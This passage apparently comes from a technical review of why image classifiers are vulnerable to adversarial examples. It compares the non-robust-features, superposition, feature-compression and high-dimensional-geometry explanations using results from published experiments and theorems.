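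Finally, the view implies that better optimisation or less overfitting alone cannot remove the weakness. As long as faint patterns help to predict the label, a procedure that rewards only accuracy also rewards using them. The labels do not show which patterns people can see, so people have to supply this information, for example through the choice of Δ(x) in adversarial training. This also applies to the rebuilt images, because the group made them using a constraint from a robust network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) makes the related philosophical point that these features are useful for prediction and count as non-robust because people cannot recognise them.

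A limit on pixel distance conveys only a small part of what people know about images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which got different labels from two of the classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people on about half of the pictures made to split it from another classifier. The average had to be exactly half, because exactly one classifier in each pair agreed with each choice. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

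Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a better test because they were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These classifiers had learned to ignore small pixel changes, but they still did not divide images into classes as people do.

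## The view that networks pack too many features into too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility of networks to patterns in the images, but a newer explanation attributes it to how a network stores the patterns it has learned. In what researchers call superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can shift one of them by making tiny changes to many others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to store features this way, and suggested a link to adversarial examples.

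### Features as directions

The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, so they form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Elhage and colleagues assume that a network represents each feature, such as a curve or a floppy ear, as a direction in this space. If w₁, w₂ and so on are directions of length 1, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the strengths of the features in an image, the activations are

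h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

A later layer can read off feature i by measuring how far h extends in the direction wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ).

The number wᵢ·wⱼ is the overlap between two features, and it is zero if their directions are at right angles. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If a layer has more than m features, some of them must overlap, and the sum on the right, called interference, distorts the reading.

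Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. The smallest example has two features and one unit, which stores h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If only the first is present, with strength 0.8, the recovered values are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If both are present with strength 0.8, they cancel and both recovered values are 0. But if each feature appears independently in 5% of images, both appear in only 0.25%. Giving the unit to one feature would lose the other every time it appeared.

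The ReLU makes this worthwhile, because it sets the unwanted negative reading to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any linear reading misses at least half the variance of each. In larger layers, networks can also remove weak positive interference by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU.

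### How small overlaps add up

This protection works for the combinations of features that occur in natural data, but an attacker can choose other combinations. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 400 other features by 0.05 each, and the directions of all the features in the input are at right angles to one another. If three of the 400 are present with strength 1, the interference is 0.15, and subtracting a small constant can remove it.

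A perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over the 400 other features changes each by 0.1/√400 = 0.005, and each change moves the target's reading by 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025. These effects add up to 0.1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.005 if their signs are random, because most of them cancel. When the signs match, the perturbation moves the reading as much as one of the same length aimed at the target itself, although it leaves the target's own input direction unchanged.

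Superposition involves the same arithmetic as the linear explanation, but it also gives a reason why the many small weights would exist. Elhage and colleagues point out that these weights could remain even with unlimited training data, since storing extra features lowers the average error.

In the example, the best perturbation combines the target's own direction with the other 400 and moves the reading by √(1 + 400 × 0.05²) = √2 times the perturbation's length. If the directions all have length 1 and are spread evenly, this factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension. The ResNet-56 described earlier was about a hundred times as steep in the adversarial direction as between two photographs. Overlap in a single layer would need some 10,000 features per dimension to produce a factor that large.

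Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlap again. Seven layers that each doubled the effect would multiply it by 128, but that figure is probably too high, for the same reason that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants overstates the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Toy models with adjustable overlap

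In an artificial model, researchers know the features and can measure their overlap exactly. Elhage and colleagues used networks that compress a list of features x into fewer units and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps. The group allowed perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient attacks often stalled because most ReLUs were at zero, so the group used WᵀW to calculate the best attack on each feature and chose the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This result fits the square-root rule if one measures damage as squared error, the loss these models minimise.

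Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models with 100 features and 20 units. They controlled superposition through sparsity, varying how often each feature appeared from every input to 10% of inputs. Sparser features led the models to store more of them, and vulnerability also rose, with one clear dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip.

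Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect rather than create it, because with fewer features present, more ReLUs are at zero and block the attack. They also tested the reverse direction by training models adversarially at the same levels of sparsity. This made the models less vulnerable and lowered the number of features per dimension. The average off-diagonal overlap was about twice as high in a non-robust model as in a robust one.

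Many of the adversarially trained models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how features overlap matters as well as how much. In an earlier test, Elhage and colleagues had to train against perturbations 80% as long as the input to remove superposition completely.

These experiments show that superposition can make a network vulnerable. We can't infer from them how much of an image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition, because the toy models have almost no other weakness to exploit. Their task is to copy the input, so without interference between features, an attacker can change an output only by changing the feature it copies.

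### Traces of superposition in ResNet18

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units, chosen from a set much larger than the layer. Researchers treat each unit as an estimate of one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the activations of a standard ResNet18 and of versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition, because fewer features with less overlap should be easier for an autoencoder to separate. They say they can think of no other change that would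 lower the reconstruction error.

The non-robust features view suggests another explanation for the result. Adversarial training may make a network drop faint but predictive patterns, which would leave fewer features and make the activations easier to reconstruct. The network would then have less superposition, but it would be robust because it no longer responds to those patterns, not because the remaining features overlap less.

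Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder units for 100,000 ordinary images and their adversarial versions. An attack with many small steps raised the average from 36 to 40 in the first layer, and from 126 to 351 at the last of the network's four main stages. One would expect this if an attack works by nudging many unrelated features. However, a one-step attack left the count at the last stage almost unchanged, at 128, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to the attack being weaker. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary images may also spread unfamiliar activations over many of its units, even if the classifier has not activated that many features.

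Gorton and Lewis think that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples, and they list six known phenomena that it might explain, including the result of the relabelled-image experiment. They acknowledge that they measured superposition in ResNet18 only by proxy and had no way to change it directly. Elhage and colleagues declined to estimate how much superposition matters in practice.

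### Overlap between class directions

The last layer of a classifier is an exception because its feature directions are known. The score of class c is w_c·h, where h holds the activations before the last layer and w_c holds the weights for that class. A standard ResNet-18 has 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) used these directions to predict attacks.

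They began with an artificial task. Each input contains sparse amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m units with a matrix Wₑ and then computes k scores. The perturbation that most raises the score of class t relative to class s points in the direction

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The group compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units. The match is weak evidence for superposition, because in any linear network the formula gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores, whether or not the class directions overlap.

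Varying the amount of compression is more informative. When the network had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because every perturbation that changed the network's prediction also changed which class had the largest total. The table gives robust accuracy at several levels of compression.

| Network | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
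|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone does not explain the decline, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five units but 11.1% with eight classes in two units.

The training data can also lead separate networks to the same overlaps. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged six class directions in two dimensions quite differently, and the correlation between their patterns of overlap was only 0.18. It rose to 0.92 when the group placed the classes in a ring and made neighbours likely to appear together. Transfer of adversarial examples between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the data became more structured. If superposition causes the vulnerability, shared training data can explain why different networks have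 it in common.

### What happened in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers (networks built on self-attention) with a narrow layer of m units before the class scores. They also tested two other designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer. They used images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

An attack that turns "truck" into "car" also changes the scores of other classes, for example by lowering "horse" and raising "ship". The group predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions and compared its predictions with the actual effects. The table shows the results for vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between class directions, and the budget is 2/255.

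| Units before the scores | Overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell with wider layers in the other two designs and on the other image collections. The correlation follows largely from the algebra of the last layer, because an attack that moves the activations along w_t − w_s must change the score of every other class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). It describes how an attack changes the other classes' scores and doesn't measure how easily the attack succeeds.

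Widening the layer from 2 to 10 units cut the overlap by four fifths but hardly changed robust accuracy, which measures how easily attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with ordinary accuracy. The figures are also evidence against overlap between class directions being the main source of fragility in these networks. Overlap between unknown features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but nobody has reduced that overlap directly in an image classifier to see whether robustness improves.

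On CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes, with "cat" close to "dog". Networks that started from a vision transformer already trained on millions of other photographs did not show this similarity. They classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and their class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. Networks probably share overlaps in the last layer when they have trouble telling the same classes apart. Overlap in that layer would not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks that rarely confuse any classes.

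Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to matter most in networks with little capacity relative to their task.

### Using too little of a feature

A related explanation involves a different kind of compression. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are fragile because they base their decisions on a compressed version of the input. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into theorems, which show that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of input coordinates.

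In one of their theorems, every input has the form

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_d a_d,

where each z is +1 or −1, and each a is a fixed direction whose d entries are independent standard normal numbers. The label is z_d. The network is linear and outputs exactly the right value, +1 or −1, for all 2ᵈ possible inputs.

For the network's output to be exact, it must not depend on any z except the last, so the weight vector must be perpendicular to a₁, …, a_{d−1}. This leaves only one possible direction. The length of a_d is about √d, but its component along that direction typically has a length of only about 1. The output depends on the label only through this short component, so an attacker who cancels it reaches the decision boundary.

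Gao and colleagues compare this network with a classifier that returns the label of the nearest of the 2ᵈ original inputs. With high probability, inputs with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart, so this classifier withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d. For d = 3,072, the perturbation lengths that the two classifiers withstand differ by a factor of about 55, ignoring constants.

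This mechanism doesn't require superposition. The theorem has d features in d dimensions, and in the group's main test a hidden layer of 3,000 units received only 12 input values. Superposition leaves some interference in place because the interference is usually harmless. The linear network in the theorem removes all interference on the original inputs, which leaves it only a small part of the relevant feature and makes it fragile. Gao and colleagues therefore dispute the advice to remove non-robust features from the training data. A non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, and a robust classifier may need it.

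These assumptions are strong, since photographs are not sums of random directions, and classifiers are not linear and do not produce exact target values. For nonlinear networks, the group gives a less formal argument. Along the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class, the difference g between the two classes' scores changes at a rate of ‖∇g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient of g and the line. An attacker who follows the gradient changes g at the full rate ‖∇g‖, so if the gradient's length stays roughly constant, the attacker needs to move only about |cos θ| times as far. Boundary tilting brings a flat boundary closer by the same factor, so the argument describes the misalignment but does not explain why training would cause it in photograph classifiers.

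In the test with 12 input values, the theory predicted that the trained linear networks would be 0.33 times as robust as the nearest-input classifier on average, and the measured ratio was 0.36. There is much less evidence from photographs. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pairing an English springer with an Afghan hound, and expressed the perturbation as a share of half the distance between the two. The predicted shares ranged from 0.035 to 0.081 and the measured ones from 0.061 to 0.083, but for one pair the measured share was more than twice the prediction. For three of the pairs, the average cosine along the line was 0.002 to 0.003, far below the predicted shares. The predictions were higher because they also included changes in the gradient's length along the line, so the angle alone does not determine how far away the boundary is.

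## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

In the explanations so far, adversarial examples come from something particular to neural networks, such as their steep scores, their training or the way they store features. In 2018, several groups argued that the network may hardly matter. They showed that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier that makes a few mistakes can have a mistake close to almost every input. Their argument rests on concentration of measure, a fact about high-dimensional shapes that mathematicians knew long before deep learning.

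### Nearly every point is close to half of the sphere

Take a sphere of radius 1 and mark its southern hemisphere. On an ordinary globe, a band of width 0.1 north of the equator adds little, and the hemisphere and the band together cover 55% of the surface. In a space with n dimensions, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, put the covered share at no less than

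1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε² / 2),

where ε is the width of the band, measured along the surface. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −15.4 and the exponential is about 0.0000002. All but roughly one in seven million points therefore lie in the hemisphere or within 0.1 of it, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.018. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it exceeds 0.1 only when it is more than five times its typical size.

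The same holds for any other region that covers half of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes grow least when one extends their edges, shows that such a region grows at least as much as the hemisphere when both are extended by ε.

A useful classifier's errors cover far less than half of the inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, handle this case by using concentration twice. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. The points within 0.052 of an error must then cover more than half of the sphere. Otherwise, the remaining points would cover at least half, and extending that region by 0.052 would cover more than 99% of the sphere. The extended region would have to contain an error, which is impossible because the remaining points are all more than 0.052 from any error.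 Extending the points within 0.052 of an error by another 0.052 covers 99% of the sphere, so almost every point is within about 0.1 of an error.

If CIFAR-10 images lay on such a sphere, with a radius equal to their typical length of about 28, this distance would be almost 3. That is small compared with the length of the image, but more than the usual budget of 8/255 allows. It is also about forty times the distance at which ResNet-56 changed its label in the earlier example.

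### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem in which this geometry holds exactly. Every input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

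They then searched for errors with a gradient attack that had to stay on the sphere, so the true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. All the adversarial examples it found lie on the data manifold, so leaving the manifold cannot explain them.

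The group proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹ is the function used in the guarantee for randomised smoothing. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. To double the distance, a classifier would have to cut its errors from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Sixty networks of three designs, one of them with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters, all came close to the limit during training. Given how often they erred, they were about as robust as any classifier could be.

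The limit does not apply to a classifier without errors, and here one is easy to write down: check whether the input's length exceeds 1.15. One of the three designs, a network that squares its hidden units, can learn such a rule. Its boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached this solution. With a million examples, more than 300 of the 500 values fell outside the range, yet its estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. A typical input has many coordinates of similar size, so values that are too large and too small average out. An attacker looks for an input that lies mostly along the bad ones.

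*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data. The method uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost exactly √2 times its radius apart. Geometry therefore makes rare errors dangerous in this problem, but not unavoidable.

### What the theorems assume about images

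Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to every space in which the share of points further than b from any region covering half of the space is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n), for fixed numbers k₁ and k₂. Spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions meet this condition after suitable scaling. So do lists of independent values, when distance is the number of values that differ. With 3,072 independent values and an error rate of 1%, changing about 170 of the values is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, since neighbours usually have similar colours. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not establish whether natural images meet the condition.

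Shafahi and colleagues consider images in the cube of all permitted pixel values, and their theorem does not require the classifier to make any errors on unaltered images. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

a random image of this class is either an error already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. The number U is the highest density of the class, compared with images spread evenly over the cube. If U is 1 and ε is 1, the probability is 99.97%.

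But a class with U = 1 consists of television static. If the images of a class used only half of the range of each colour value, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is more than the distance between some photographs of different classes. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even when U is 1. A better proof could not guarantee much more, because a classifier that divides the cube by whether a single colour value is above or below one half has only about 6% of the cube within 8/255 of its boundary.

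The same paper shows that adding pixels does not by itself tighten the limits. Suppose we enlarge MNIST digits b times in each direction by copying pixels. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples at distance ε for a given share of images, every classifier of the enlarged digits has them at distance bε, and the reverse also holds. Each image's norm also grows b times, so the distance relative to the norm is unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images matters more. Even after adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool than one for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have almost the same number of coordinates.

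Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid assuming that images fill the cube. They suppose that a smooth function g, such as an image generator, turns a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers into an image. If g has a Lipschitz constant of L and no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images with an adversarial example within η is at least

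1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If images are scaled so that their average length matches that of z, they have a length of about √d, so a perturbation of size 2L is small by comparison only if d is large and g is smooth.

To get numbers, they trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a share of the average image length.

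| Classifier | Any change to the image | Only changes that give another generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for all classifiers | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 0.023% | 0.48% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.020% | 0.59% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.20% | 0.83% |

The standard Wide ResNet changes its label at 1/500 of the distance that the theorem allows. Part of this gap probably comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, which makes the limit too high. Even so, the theorem does not show that the observed fragility is unavoidable.

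The geometric view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a small share δ of the images, the share guaranteed to have a perturbation that changes both labels is at most 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. However, the proof shows only that a common perturbation exists, and an attack on one network might find a different one.

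A theorem that applies to every classifier also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural images. The experiments in which people resisted perturbations when given enough time are therefore evidence against the theorems' assumptions, unless perturbations designed specifically to fool human vision would succeed.

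### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the geometry to noisy copies of a single image, where the distribution is known exactly. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and the classifier gets a share μ of copies wrong after someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number. The nearest error is therefore at a distance of

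−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this is about 0.23 in any number of dimensions, but the length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions. A typical noise vector is 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17 long in three dimensions and 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 long for a CIFAR-10 image. So if 1% of noisy images at a distance of about 5.5 are misclassified, this implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer. To keep the nearest error at a distance of 1, the error rate under this noise would have to be below 10⁻²³.

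The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts, but some did not, including a photograph of a panda. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "miniature poodle", and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

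For noisy images, the link holds whatever the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, for any classifier with an error rate μ below one half on the noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. The bound does not apply to the original photograph, which could in principle sit in the middle of a large region without errors. An adversarially trained MNIST network comes close to this exception, since it resists small perturbations without being any more accurate under noise.

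On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise, and training on noisy images made networks moderately more robust to attacks. Several published defences that turned out only to hide the gradient from attackers did not improve accuracy under noise, so accuracy under noise is a useful check on a defence. But errors on noisy images are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

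Random noise rarely changes a network's label unless it is much longer than the adversarial perturbation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that, for an image near a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation of a fixed relative length crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and an attack fooled them on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, at least one of them changed the label for only 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. An attack fooled a standard ImageNet network on 94% of photographs, but random perturbations of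 up to ten times the length changed the label for only 2.5% of those.

These figures are low, but far higher than a single flat boundary would produce. A random perturbation ten times as long as the adversarial one would push a CIFAR-10 image across such a boundary about once in 70 million tries. Either the attack missed errors closer to the image, or the boundary comes near the image in many directions, as Paiton and colleagues found.

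### Real classes are far apart

If images of different classes were very close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Images | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Attack budget |
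|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every dataset, the closest two images with different labels are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds after a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels were removed.

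When all classes are at least 2r apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives each image the label of the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest member. An image that belongs to a class has distance 0 to it and at least 2r to every other class. A perturbation shorter than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the image's own class remains the nearest. The distances also change gradually, so this classifier is smooth in the Lipschitz sense. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

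This is consistent with the theorems. The nearest-class rule makes no errors on the data, so there is no error region to extend. Classes separated by gaps also cannot be spread evenly through the cube, so U is large.

The proof depends on the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the collections. They acknowledge that closer pairs may exist but think such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. In MNIST, the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, yet Tramèr and colleagues showed, by altering digits, that a change of 0.3 can be enough to turn one digit into another. These altered digits are possible images, but the measurement missed them because they weren't in the collection.

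### How concentrated real images are

Another reply estimates how fragile concentration forces classifiers to be on real data, by searching for an error region that contains a given share of the images but has few others nearby. Finding one such region shows that a classifier can make errors at that rate without every image being close to an error.

Gilmer and colleagues found a set of possible errors for MNIST that is far from most images. It consists of the images past a cutoff at one end of a direction in which the digits vary widely. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it in ℓ2 distance. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified fewer digits, 0.7%, but the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Errors can be farther from most images in MNIST than on a sphere because the MNIST images are stretched along a few directions.

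*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned the search into a general method and found a large gap between the best robust networks and the limit in most settings. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best error region it found and the images within reach of that region made up 18.1% of the data. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched among regions with a flat edge and lowered this to 6.3% for an error region of the same size. One of the more robust networks whose perceptual manifolds Salvatore and colleagues measured fails on at least 29% of images at this budget. The 2021 paper concludes that concentration is not an important factor in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on image collections like CIFAR-10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning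 about geometry, one that probably cannot explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

However, these regions are chosen for their position, and no trained network has errors there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) points out that classifiers tend to err on images whose labels are uncertain. Requiring the error region to contain such images lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy in every setting tested, including one where the limit based on concentration alone was 90%. The true limit for classifiers with realistic errors may therefore be lower than the half-space estimate suggests.

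### Why existence does not settle the matter

Both replies show that geometry does not rule out a robust classifier, but neither gives a way to find one. The nearest-class rule requires complete knowledge of the classes, and the half-space construction requires the correct label of every image outside the error region.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems that can be learned accurately but not robustly. Each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. But every learning method's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%, which is hardly better than guessing. The training examples contain enough information to classify new data accurately, but not enough to identify the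 correct robust classifier.

Computing time can be another obstacle. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples contain enough information to identify one. This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which fixes the number of examples first and then constructs problems too hard for that number. Even with enough information, finding a robust classifier may still be infeasible, and Daniely credits Bubeck and colleagues with cases where robust training takes more computation than ordinary training. Those cases and the 2024 theorem concern specially constructed problems, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is one of them.

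## Whether the cause lies in the data or in the network

The vulnerability comes at least partly from the data if a perturbation towards "cat" contains something that helps to recognise real cats. Any network trained on those data may then acquire it. If the perturbation only exploits a quirk of one trained network, the vulnerability comes from that network, and better training might remove it. Engstrom and colleagues describe these cases as two worlds, with adversarial examples being features in the first and bugs in the second.

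Two tests, the relabelled-image experiment and transfer, are relevant to the question. In the relabelled-image experiment, a new network learns from perturbed images labelled with the attack's target class. The table lists the predictions of each of the five views for both tests, with separate rows for the two versions of the view about unconstrained directions.

| View | Main source | Can a new network learn from relabelled images? | Do perturbations transfer? |
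|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny changes add up | Network | Yes, if both networks resemble the same linear classifier | Yes, on the same condition |
| Unconstrained directions: leftover random weights | Network | No | No |
| Unconstrained directions: training bias | Both | Yes | Yes, after similar training on the same data |
| Predictive patterns people do not see | Data | Yes | Yes, if both networks learn the same patterns |
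| Too many features in too few dimensions | Network, with overlaps shaped by the data | Yes, as far as the perturbation contains the target's own features | Yes, if the overlaps are similar |
| High-dimensional geometry | The space of images | No prediction | A shared perturbation exists, but an attack may miss it |

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that work on one network only. He trained a ResNet-18 called f on CIFAR-10, and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from other random starting weights. For an image x with true label y and target label t, his attack looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

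loss(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

The attack has to make the network f output the target class while the other ten networks still output the true label. Nakkiran tested the resulting images on another ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelled-image experiment using the fixed rule that labels each image as the next class. A high score on the shifted labels again means the new network relied on the visible shapes.

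| Attack and budget | Fools f | New network gives the same wrong label | After retraining: correct labels | After retraining: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, and the new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. He concludes that standard attacks find features, but that bugs are abundant too. He pictures the gradient as two parts, one that follows real differences between the classes and one that is random and leads off the data manifold. A standard attack steps along both. The first part may make an image of a dog slightly bluer when the target is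 "plane", because planes usually appear against the sky.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out bugs, and that removing every bug would still leave the useful features for an attacker to exploit. They also said that Nakkiran's result supported their view. They had found a link between whether adversarial images transfer, meaning they fool other networks too, and whether a network can learn from them after they are relabelled. Nakkiran's images fit that link because they don't transfer and networks don't learn useful features from them.

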